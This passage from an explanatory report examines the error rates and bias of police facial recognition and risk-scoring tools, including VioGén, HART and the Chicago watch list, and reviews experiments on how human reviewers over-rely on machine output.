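The fall from 56 to 14 percent means that 420 of every 1,000 searches stopped producing a possible match, but it does not show how many useful leads the forces lost. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.90 still let the software find 92 percent of the people who were in the database. If police pictures were as good as the test pictures, most of the lost matches must have been to the wrong person. But many correct matches may have scored too low if police pictures were much worse. The forces probably lost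 both false leads and real suspects. To find out how many of each, they would have had to record which leads proved correct, and inspectors later found that they generally could not show what the searches had achieved.

Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raised the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias. The documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from national database searches as of November 2025. Hampshire officers arrested Alvi Choudhury two months later. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned, but not arrested, because of a wrong match.

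The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use, but the published figures narrow it down. The Home Office gives a success rate of over 99 percent for the operational setting, and in the laboratory's test the software reached that rate only at about 0.80 or below. An oversight board should ask for the exact setting, since the false positive rate at 0.70 is twelve times the rate at 0.80. The ICO, the data regulator, heard of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

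### Image quality, database size and newer software

The published error rates are hard to apply to real searches, partly because the test pictures were generally better. Most showed volunteers facing the camera, in focus and close up, with about 200 pixels between their eyes. A burglar on a shop camera may be looking down, half in shadow and a few dozen pixels wide. The laboratory warns that scores change with picture quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold accordingly.

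Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, who ran face recognition tests for the US standards institute NIST, reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2* (2018) that the best algorithms could find a person among 12 million with an error rate below 0.2 percent, given good portraits. But for at least a tenth of images, because of ageing or poor quality, correct matches scored so low that no threshold could separate them from false ones. Algorithms have improved since then, but an investigator with a blurred still should not rely on an accuracy figure from sharp portraits.

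The other difference is that the national database is over a hundred times larger than the test database. As with live watchlists, the false positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of photographs while the rate is low. This proportion does not hold across such a large increase, because a rate cannot exceed 100 percent, but false positives should still be much more common in the national database at the same threshold.

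The mix of people in police records also differs from the mix in the test. Of the arrests the laboratory used for its comparison, 69 percent were of White men and only 1 percent were of Black women. A White man's picture therefore has far more potential lookalikes in police records than it had in the test, and the gaps between groups may be wider or narrower in practice than in the test.

Some of the bias comes from using old software. Cognitec released the version in the national database in 2020 and has updated it several times since. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* compares two algorithms that Cognitec submitted to NIST. In the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, the false match rate fell from 1.9 percent with the 2018 version to 0.5 percent with the 2024 version. These rates are for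 comparisons between single pairs of photographs, so they can't be measured against the search results above.

The Home Office has chosen a different supplier, Idemia, and the laboratory tested its software on the same volunteers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for pictures of two different people was 3,051. At any threshold between these scores, the software found everyone in the database and returned no strangers, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

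That is a much better result than Cognitec's, but the true error rate may still be above zero. Even if the 3,914 searches for absent people had all involved different faces, a system that errs once in 1,300 searches would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes. In fact the searches covered only about 400 faces, in good pictures and against a small database. The threshold also matters. At a looser setting of 2,010, the software returned a wrong candidate in 9.1 percent of searches for absent Black women and 3.2 percent of those for absent White women, although with so few volunteers that gap could be due to chance.

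The Home Office originally expected the new software to be running in 2026, but Biometric Update reports that the department now plans to make it available to police in 2027. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, but that police can consider changing them later as a matter of operational policy. Unless somebody outside the police can question such a change, forces could loosen the new threshold for the same reasons they loosened the old one.

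### How many live alerts are right

Very few people who walk past a live facial-recognition camera are on the watchlist, so even if the system rarely makes mistakes, most of its alerts can be wrong.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags 90 percent of those 20, or 18 people, and falsely flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, or about 10 people. An officer who receives one of these 28 alerts has a 64 percent chance of facing the right person.

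If only two listed people walk past, the system produces on average 1.8 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so just 15 percent of the alerts are right. Only the number of listed people in the crowd has changed; the software, the threshold and the error rates are the same.

The term "false alert rate" can refer to false alerts as a share of faces scanned or as a share of all alerts. In this example, the first figure is 0.01 percent and the second is 85 percent. A force that publishes only the first makes the system look almost infallible, but the second is the one that matters to a person whom an officer stops.

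The College of Policing suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by who are not on the list should trigger an alert. This is a weak safeguard, because at that limit the crowd of 100,000 with 20 listed people would produce 18 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so again only 15 percent of the alerts would be correct.

Current systems can do far better than this. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports on another product that UK police might use. The laboratory ran the software on video of volunteers walking past cameras during real police deployments. At a threshold of 55, which some operational deployments have used, it detected 89 percent of the volunteers on the watchlist. It gave a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 people not on the watchlist when the list held 18,000 people, and for about 1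 in 57,000 when it held 1,800.

Differences between groups at this setting were small enough to be due to chance. At a threshold of 50 they were too large to be due to chance, and with the longer list the worst-affected group had more than 1 false alert per 1,000 people. Detection also varied by location. The system detected 93 percent of listed volunteers on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84 percent on another day in Oxford Street. All the filming took place in bright weather. The laboratory had also asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, and someone trying to avoid the police is less likely to keep their face in view.

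The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use live facial-recognition software from the Japanese company NEC. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) reports that the laboratory's 2023 test likewise found settings with no significant difference between groups.

### What the Metropolitan Police's figures show

The Metropolitan Police publishes the results of each deployment in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The rows from 6 January to 16 October cover 295 deployments and add up to an estimated 4.65 million faces, 2,878 alerts, 17 confirmed false alerts and 1,496 arrests. On these figures, about 99.4 percent of the alerts were right.

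This is far better than the 64 percent in the invented example, for two reasons. The force's cameras produced about 62 correct alerts per 100,000 faces, compared with 18 in the example, so people on its lists seem to be fairly common in the places where it uses the cameras. They also produced only 0.4 false alerts per 100,000 faces, compared with 10 in the example, which is a much larger difference in proportion.

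The false alert rate is also far below the rate in the earlier test. In 2023 a watchlist of 10,000 produced a false alert for about 1 in 6,000 people. At that rate, 4.65 million faces would produce more than 770 false alerts. The force's lists are now even longer, mostly between 17,000 and 18,700 people. A stricter threshold may explain much of the gap, since every 2026 deployment ran at 0.64. If so, the force probably also misses more of the people it is looking for. Its records cannot show this, because nobody counts the wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert.

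The force's own officers decide whether an alert was right. They listed about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, presumably because they could not speak to the person. Even if all of these were wrong, almost 98 percent of alerts would still have been correct.

Some entries contain mistakes. For a deployment in Catford on 10 September, the force lists 13 alerts in total, but also 13 true alerts and one false alert, which add up to 14. For one in Uxbridge on 1 October, it gives a false alert rate of 0.00008 percent, which is a hundred times too low. These mistakes hardly affect the totals, but a supervisor should notice them. The force calculates its rates as a share of faces scanned, so a deployment in Cricklewood on 3 August has a reported false alert rate of 0.028 percent, although one of its six alerts was wrong.

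Just over half of the alerts led to an arrest. In the rest, officers recorded another outcome or took no action, perhaps because the person was complying with a court order or the watchlist entry was out of date. An alert can therefore count as correct in these figures even if the person should no longer have been on the watchlist.

Since the force began using live facial recognition regularly, the share of its alerts that were false has fallen from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The 2026 figures are in line with the previous year's. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in a year, which is also about 0.4 per 100,000.

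Another force's trial shows why these results do not carry over to every deployment. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations over six months and received one alert, which was false. That is a lower rate of false alerts per face scanned than the Metropolitan Police's, but the system detected nobody on its watchlist, so none of its alerts were correct. One alert is too few to estimate how often alerts would be correct. Still, a force that wants to rely on London's 99 percent needs to show that its own crowds contain as many people from its watchlist.

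The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people involved in false alerts in London in the year to September 2025 were Black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. But a small sample can still be informative when the imbalance is this large. If 40 percent of the people scanned were Black, which is well above the Black share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten about one time in 80.

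The imbalance could have causes other than biased software. The force may place its cameras where more Black people live, and Black passers-by have more potential lookalikes on a watchlist that includes many Black people. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to estimate the ethnic makeup of the crowds and compare it with that of the watchlists.

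## Turning a risk score into a police decision

When an officer receives a risk score, no fact can disprove it the way an alibi can disprove a face match. The officer can only check whether the answers behind the score are true and whether they leave out anything important.

Spain's VioGén is probably the largest system of this kind. Police use it to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for some 831,500 women, according to the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), which introduced the current version, VioGén-2.

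### How VioGén grades a case

Under the instruction, which took effect on 30 June 2025, an officer first checks whether the system already holds a case on the couple. The officer, never the woman herself, then fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children. Officers must try to compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses, relatives, documents and the colleagues who went to the scene, and should mark as few answers as possible "not known". They assess the risk even if she does not want to make a complaint.

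Two of these rules are hard to follow together. Officers may complete the form only once they have enough corroborated information, but they must finish it before the woman leaves the station. They can redo it until they send the case file to the court, so a supervisor should check whether anyone went back to it after the first night.

The software gives each answer a weight and adds up the weights. The ministry has not disclosed the full formula, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reproduces the cut-offs of an earlier form, which the developers built and tested on 3,907 cases from late 2015. In that version, a total of 21.8 counted as low risk and 22 as medium. The developers chose cut-offs intended to keep the number of women in the lowest grade who would be attacked again small, place most serious cases above medium, and fit the number of cases in each grade to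 the resources available for protection.

Because of the last aim, a "low risk" grade partly reflects how many women the police thought they could protect. Eticas goes further and concludes that the system gives only as many "extreme" grades as the police can afford. That is an overstatement, because the cut-offs don't change from day to day with the budget.

Until 2025 there were five grades. The table shows how Eticas reports that active cases were spread across them in 2021, and how soon police had to reassess each case, according to Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, a group of researchers in Valencia:

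| Grade | Share of active cases, 2021 | Police reassess within |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.3% | 90 days |
| Low | 41.8% | 60 days |
| Medium | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |

VioGén-2 drops the "negligible" grade. The ministry explains that the name didn't fit, because some women given that grade later suffered serious attacks. The new "low" grade means roughly the risk faced by the average woman who reports violence, which is well above that of the average woman in the population. A victim told that her risk is low is unlikely to understand it that way.

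Each grade carries protection measures that police must apply, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). In earlier versions of the system, women with low grades mostly got follow-up calls. At higher grades, police patrolled near the woman's home and tracked the man's movements, and in extreme cases they guarded her around the clock.

### Do officers simply accept the grade?

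VioGén-2 does not use machine learning. The instruction leaves the final decision to the officer, who can disagree with the result. In the previous version, officers could raise a grade but not lower it. The new instruction is worded more broadly and lets them modify the result when they have information that warrants it, as long as they follow the protocol's rules.

Accounts of VioGén often say that officers keep the computer's grade in 95 percent of cases. Eticas attributes the figure to a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave the New York Times the same figure in 2024, but the resulting article, which appeared in The Star, cites no new data. The only documented source is therefore more than a decade old and predates several revisions of the form,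 including the one now in use. Eticas also misstates the figure at one point as 95 percent of officers, although most officers may change a grade from time to time even if 95 percent of grades stand.

As with face matches, officers may agree with the software when it is right, so even an up-to-date figure of 95 percent would not prove over-reliance. The officer's judgement also goes into VioGén's grade, because the officer decides whether the man's jealousy counts as extreme and whether the threats have escalated. An officer who is worried about a woman may answer "yes" to the doubtful questions and then have no reason to change the result.

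Cases where the file contradicts the grade would provide better evidence. An auditor could take 200 files that mention a danger the form does not cover and count how often officers raised the grade. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the automatic grade more when the pandemic increased their workload. If that is right, it is more worrying than the 95 percent figure, because a heavier workload does not make the software more accurate. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the system's. This would also show how often the grade changes an officer's mind, which later experiments with police users have tried to measure.

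### What 55 deaths out of 98 can show

The New York Times examined a Spanish judicial agency's reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after VioGén had assessed their risk. The system had graded 55 of them, more than half, as negligible or low risk.

But most women are graded low risk, so many of the deaths will be among them even if the tool works well. Suppose police grade 85,000 cases as low risk and 15,000 as high, and ten women in each group die. Half of the women who die were graded low risk, but the death rate is 1.2 per 10,000 in the low group and 6.7 in the high group, more than five times as high.

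The real figures follow the same pattern. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that 64 of 94 women killed between 2007 and 2016 after an earlier report had been given one of the two lowest grades. But in the cases from 2013 to 2015, the share that ended in a killing rose with the grade, from 0.01 percent to 0.32 percent. The difference in danger may be even larger, because police give women with high grades more protection, which has presumably kept some of them alive.

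None of this proves that the tool is good enough, and several findings would show that it is failing:

- The rate of new attacks does not rise from one grade to the next, after allowing for protection.
- Another form, or experienced officers working without one, would pick out more of the women who are later attacked while giving no more high grades.
- The tool misses danger much more often for one group of women than for another.
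- Files of women with low grades regularly contain warnings that the form ignored or that officers never entered.

To test the first of these, outsiders would need the number of cases, new attacks and deaths for each grade. The ministry has refused to disclose the grades of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. It argues that analysing them would mislead, because some women died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. The ministry could address both problems by also publishing the date of the last assessment and the identity of the partner it concerned, so neither is a good reason to withhold the grades.

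Non-fatal attacks are common enough to give a clearer picture, and the reported rate is high for a grade called "low". According to ministry figures in the New York Times investigation, about 14 percent of women with that grade reported being harmed again, compared with about 8 percent of those with a negligible grade.

### When people trust a low grade

Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén graded her risk as negligible. The next day, with a black eye, she asked a court for a restraining order, and the judge refused, citing the grade and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and to protect her.

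AlgorithmWatch describes a similar refusal from 2018. Itziar P., a psychologist from Castellón, gave police recordings in which her husband threatened that they would all end up dead. The police rated the risk as low, and a judge, relying partly on that rating, let him keep seeing their two daughters. Seven months later he killed both girls and himself. The form mainly assessed danger to the woman, so the rating was a poor basis for deciding whether he should see the children. A 2019 revision added a separate warning for children at risk.

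The ministry's manual, *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), describes an assessment as an estimate that helps professionals decide, and warns that it never proves the events a woman has reported. By the same reasoning, a low risk grade does not disprove them.

A low risk score can do harm even after a judge has granted protection. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack at their home outside Madrid. Police accepted the "low risk" result, but she obtained a restraining order a few days later. Her husband moved in less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her publicly funded lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police would do nothing because the risk score was low. Seven weeks after the beating, her husband killed her.

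Neighbours who had heard Hemid's screams and staff at her children's school who had noticed signs of trouble told the New York Times that the police never interviewed them. This looks like over-reliance, since officers could have gathered evidence that contradicted the grade. However, the police have not released the completed form, so outsiders cannot tell whether the missing information would have changed the result. According to a report of the interview, Hemid was tired and wanted to go home.

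Many women hold back information from the police because they are afraid or ashamed, or because they depend on the man for money. One woman, Luz, kept getting low risk grades because she told the police little, and some of the officers knew her personally. After she found a specialist lawyer, her grade went up to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection, though the danger may have been much the same before.

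A high grade can also mislead a judge. Since 2019 VioGén has run a second calculation, the H-scale, to identify men who might kill. Martínez Garay and colleagues work out what would happen if judges jailed every man it flags. About 16 women a year are killed after an earlier report, and the scale would flag the killer in at best 13 of those cases. But it flags about 11,000 cases, so judges would have to jail some 846 men for each killing they prevented. They conclude that the same warning can justify more police protection but not pre-trial detention, because an unnecessary patrol does a man little harm compared with taking away his freedom.

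### The external audit and the developers' reply

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén from the inside for free. The ministry had not accepted after several meetings, so Eticas examined the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. They interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public records of killings.

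More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk grade. Eticas acknowledges that the percentages may not hold for all victims, because the women came through a support network. Their accounts still show how the questionnaire can collect bad answers, which no formula can correct.

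The audit has much weaker evidence for one of its most striking claims, that women without children systematically got lower risk scores than mothers. Eticas never saw the scores. It counted a case as missed if a woman had reported her partner, had no protection order and was later killed. Judges grant those orders, so the lack of one doesn't show that a woman's score was low. The comparison also included only 21 women without children. Six of them had an order, compared with 48 of 100 mothers, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

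The criticism of secrecy is better founded. People who helped develop VioGén or work for the ministry or the police have done most of the studies of it, and outsiders have no regular way to get the data. Martínez Garay and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to the tool, make the same complaint. Their longer report, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), also covers a prison tool and one meant to detect false police reports.

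Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the VioGén project from early on, replies that critics should judge the tool by how well it predicts new assaults, because killings are too rare to predict. In a 2017 study by the ministry's team, it scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on a common measure of accuracy. A score of 0.80 means that if you pick one woman who was attacked again and one who was not, the first has the higher risk score 80 percent of the time. The tool therefore sorts cases better than chance, which would give 50 percent, but it also makes many mistakes.

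The ministry also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. VioGén may have contributed, but so may new laws, specialist courts and changes in which women report abuse. Spain introduced the system almost everywhere at once, which left few comparable regions without it to measure its effect against.

Pueyo's best argument is that before VioGén, a woman's protection depended on the experience of the officer she happened to meet, and a young officer on a night shift might not have known what to ask. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available, and later told the New York Times that its effectiveness remained unclear. Both statements can be true, because hardly anyone has tested the other tools well either.

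### The Basque tool and its published errors

The Basque police use a different questionnaire, the EPV-R, which is a revised version of the EPV. Its developers, the psychologist Enrique Echeburúa and colleagues, published far more about its errors than the Spanish ministry has about VioGén's. They studied 1,081 men whom women had reported for violence in 2005 and 2006. The police classed 269 of them as severely violent, and the researchers picked the 20 questions that best separated these men from the other 812.

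At the recommended cut-off of 10 points, the original version missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, or 52 percent, and wrongly labelled about 19 percent of the less severe cases as severe. It was right 73 percent of the time overall. Because three-quarters of the men were less severe cases, a tool that called every man "not severe" would have been right 75 percent of the time. A tool can therefore be right in most cases overall and still miss half of the severe ones.

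Echeburúa and colleagues defended the cut-off as a reasonable balance. With a cut-off of 8, the tool would have identified about 65 percent of the severe cases but also wrongly flagged about 35 percent of the others. The revised version changed how the questions count, so these error rates may not apply to it exactly. The test also measured how well the questions identified violence that had already happened, which is easier than predicting what a man will do next.

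Basque police send the tool's result to the court with their report. A judge there has described receiving only the risk level and failing to find out what it was based on. If officers leave questions unanswered, the revised version of the tool can fill the gaps with averages, and the judge can't see this from the result. In a 2018 case, the tool gave a low grade to a man who kept walking around his former wife's home and ringing the entryphone, because none of its questions covered this kind of stalking. The judge treated the case as high risk anyway, but the man's lawyer could have cited the police's own assessment.

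A lawyer on either side should ask to see the completed form, not just the grade. The form shows which questions the officer answered, which called for a subjective judgement, and whether the facts that worry the court were recorded.

### Lists of people to watch in Chicago and Pasco County

Police use VioGén and the EPV after a woman has asked for help or her case has come to their attention. Other tools search police records for people who might become involved in violence and direct officers towards them.

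Chicago's Strategic Subject List began in 2013 with 426 people whom a model rated as most likely to become homicide victims. The model relied heavily on whether someone had been arrested with people who were later killed. Commanders received the names but little guidance on what to do with them.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, of the research organisation RAND, evaluated this pilot in 2016. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being listed made no difference to a person's risk of being shot or killed, but those on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used this list of people in danger to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

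Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were among the 426 people on the list. That is still a death rate dozens of times higher than in the city as a whole, so the model had identified people at unusual risk. But it missed more than 99 percent of the victims, and 423 of the people on the list were not killed. The police replied that they had since replaced the model with a better one.

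Later versions scored far more people. A data set the city published in 2017 had almost 400,000 entries. In January 2020, Chicago's Office of Inspector General criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over who could see the results. It also warned that the scores could lead to people facing consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction. The police had stopped using the models two months earlier.

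The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, acted on its list much more aggressively. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that people gained points for being a suspect and for arrests, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Analysts then chose the final targets by hand. Deputies visited their homes repeatedly, often without a warrant or a particular crime to investigate, and fined families for things like long grass or missing house numbers. They went to the home of one 15-year-old, who had been caught stealing motorised bicycles, at least 21 times in about four months. A former deputy said deputies were told to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued.

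Four residents sued. In a settlement in December 2024, the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, paid them $105,000 and agreed not to bring the programme back. The case did not depend on whether the scores were accurate, because even an accurate prediction that someone will offend gives deputies no right to keep visiting that person's home. The European Union now bans some predictions of this kind.

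### Durham's choice of which errors to make

Setting the cut-offs of a risk tool, like setting a face-matching threshold, means trading false alarms against missed cases. The developers of Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) made this choice openly. They considered it worse to give a low grade to someone who goes on to commit a serious crime than a high grade to someone who does not, and they built the model to avoid the first mistake while accepting more of the second.

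The developers trained HART on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It combined the votes of 509 decision trees, each of which graded an arrested person using details such as age and criminal history. "High" was a forecast of a serious offence within two years, "moderate" of a less serious one and "low" of none. When the developers tested HART on later cases, about 63 percent of its forecasts were correct.

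An invented example shows the effect of this preference. Suppose 50 of 1,000 arrested people will go on to commit a serious crime. A neutral version of the model might give a high grade to 20 of those 50 and to 20 other people. A cautious version might give a high grade to 35 of the 50 and to 150 others. The cautious version misses 15 fewer people who will commit a serious crime, but about four out of five of its high grades are wrong.

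Durham police used the HART model to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme for people at moderate risk that let them avoid prosecution if they dealt with problems such as addiction. Someone whom the model wrongly graded as high risk could therefore end up in court instead. The custody officer still made the decision, but an officer who sees a "high" grade should know that the developers deliberately made the model give it too often.

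To limit false alarms, the Basque developers chose a cut-off that missed half of the severe cases. Durham was more willing to accept false alarms in order to miss fewer serious cases. This choice determines whether the burden falls on future victims or on people who would not have done anything serious. An oversight board should ask who made it and whether they recorded their reasons.

HART, which Durham has since dropped, drew criticism for using the first part of a person's postcode. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, two of whom had worked on the model, acknowledged in 2018 that this could create a feedback loop. If police concentrate on areas with high scores, they will arrest more people there, and the new arrests will raise the scores again.

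### How arrests feed back into scores

Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* distinguishes tools that predict where crime will happen from tools that predict who will be involved. Feedback can affect both, because police records include only the offences police hear about or discover.

Suppose two men each commit ten minor offences a year, and police normally detect one in ten. One man has a high risk score, so officers visit and stop him more often and detect three of his ten. He ends the year with three new arrests, and the other man with one. If the model learns from these records, the gap between their scores will grow, although the two men behave in the same way. An accuracy test based on arrests will also count the first man's higher score as correct.

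In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied a published formula for predicting where crime will occur to drug arrests in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that Black and white residents used drugs at similar rates, but the formula would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods about twice as often as to white residents'. This was a simulation, and the Oakland police were not using the formula.

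Nobody has measured how much feedback distorted the scores in Chicago or Pasco County, but the RAND finding that listed people faced more arrests for shootings shows one way it could happen. The problem is smaller for outcomes that are recorded without police initiative. Hospitals treat gunshot wounds whether or not officers are watching the victim, but drug offences usually come to light only when officers search someone. A supervisor can limit the distortion by excluding arrests that the tool led to and arrests that ended without a charge, and by testing the scores against outcomes such as injuries.

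Records can also make someone look safer than they are. Martínez Garay and colleagues found that women born abroad are overrepresented in VioGén's lower grades. The ministry says this is because they report fewer new attacks after their first complaint. But a woman who fears deportation or who got a poor reception the first time may not go back to the police. The researchers also found that, relative to their numbers, women born abroad were five times as likely as women born in Spain to be killed after an earlier report. This gap makes the number of repeat complaints a poor measure of their safety, but it does not prove that their grades are too low, because part of it reflects the higher rate at which partners kill women born abroad in general.

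Successful protection distorts the records too. If patrols prevent attacks on women with high risk grades, their files will show few new attacks, and a developer who uses those files to revise the form may conclude that the warning signs matter less than they do. VioGén-2 does not update itself, so this can happen only when people revise it. To avoid this mistake, they would need to record what protection each woman had and account for it before changing the weights.

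## Having a person check the machine's output

Police forces rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. Custody officers in Durham could override a high grade, and Tom Hale could have told Detective Constable Reid that nobody on his candidate list was the burglar. Psychologists have tested how well people catch such mistakes, mostly with faces, and the results are poor. A force should therefore not treat a human check as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors the check catches.

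### What a reviewer is supposed to do

The reviewer decides whether any face on the candidate list belongs to the person in the probe image. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which writes guidance for the profession, recommends comparing the faces feature by feature, including the ears, the hairline, and any scars or moles. The reviewer should look for differences as well as similarities, and ask whether age, lighting or the camera angle could explain each difference. If nothing can explain one of them, the reviewer should rule the candidate out, however well the other features match. Reviewers must be able to answer "none of these" or "I can't tell" routinely, because the right person is often not in the database and many stills are too poor to compare.

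A person reviewing a risk score has to check the answers behind it and look for gaps, but may never learn whether the score was right. Most experiments on how well people check a machine's output use faces, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't.

### How researchers measure over-reliance

Agreement rates alone can't reveal over-reliance, so researchers test people on cases with known answers and control whether the advice is correct. They compare how often people are right with correct advice, with wrong advice and with none. The drop in accuracy from no advice to wrong advice shows how much people over-rely on the advice.

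Suppose people judge 75 of 100 cases correctly on their own, 85 with correct advice and 55 with wrong advice. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, they get 82 of 100 cases right, which is better than working alone. If four in ten are wrong, they get 73 right, which is worse. But even when the advice is usually correct, people do worse on the cases where it is wrong than they would alone, and catching those cases is the reason for having a reviewer.

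### How well people read a candidate list

The test closest to Hale's job comes from the Australian Passport Office, whose staff use face searches to catch people applying under a false name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) used real passport photographs and software from Cognitec, which also supplies the UK's national police search. For each applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

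The 24 passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work got 48.1 percent of them right. A comparison group of 48 untrained students and members of the public got 47.6 percent. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day comparing faces, got 69.1 percent. Guessing at random among the nine possible answers would be right about 11 percent of the time. Years of service made no difference. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

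The examiners missed the right person about as often as everyone else. They did better because they picked a wrong face less often, by about 20 percentage points when the applicant was on the list and 25 when the applicant was not. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for police, since a wrong pick can get someone arrested. The size of the examiners' advantage is uncertain because there were only seven of them.

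A detective can spend an hour on one list, so these figures may be too pessimistic about a careful review. But passport photographs are sharp and show the face from the front, unlike many stills from shop cameras. White and colleagues also think that a large database makes the reviewer's task harder. A search of a million faces turns up people who look extremely alike, and UK police search a far larger database.

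The same passport office had already taken part in a simpler test, in which officers compared a photograph with a person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*).

The order in which the machine lists candidates also affects the errors people make when checking them. The most realistic evidence comes from fingerprint work. For *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and colleagues put 3,680 candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how often the examiners wrongly ruled it out. The examiners were also more likely to make a false identification near the top of the list, even when the matching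 print appeared further down.

Scores and background information can have a similar effect on how people judge faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 online volunteers a robber's face and three presumably innocent candidates, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, volunteers rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the face with the lowest score (3.2). But the scores did not affect whom the volunteers identified, as each candidate got about a third of the choices.

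In a second task, the candidates came with short biographies, again assigned at random. Among the volunteers who identified somebody, 51 percent chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before, and 26 percent chose the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the robbery, which should have ruled him out. Some of that 26 percent may not have read his biography, since only 21 of the 149 volunteers passed the attention check. The result is still a warning for searches of custody photographs, because everyone in that collection has a police record that the reviewer may be able to look up.

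### How a label changes the answer

Other experiments use just two faces and a label that gives a supposed verdict. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three of these, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. Every student judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which 195 showed one person and 15 showed two. The label read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments 60 percent of the labels were correct, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were unresolved. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the students lost when a label was wrong instead of correct:

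| Conditions | Loss on pictures of one person | Loss on pictures of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Students told to ignore the labels | 9 | 8 |
| Students told to check the labels | 18 | 22 |
| Students saw no wrong labels until the last third of the test | 25 | 39 |

The last row comes closest to the situation of a police reviewer who has seen the software be right for months. Its figure is also the least certain, because each student saw only one mislabelled pair of different people in that final part.

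In the second experiment, students judging pictures of two different people were right 69 percent of the time when the label was unresolved, 70 percent when it was correct and 48 percent when it was wrong. A correct label therefore raised accuracy by one point, while a wrong one lowered it by 21. At those rates, labels improve accuracy on such pairs only if fewer than about one in 22 is wrong. This ratio is rough because each student saw only three wrongly labelled pairs of this kind.

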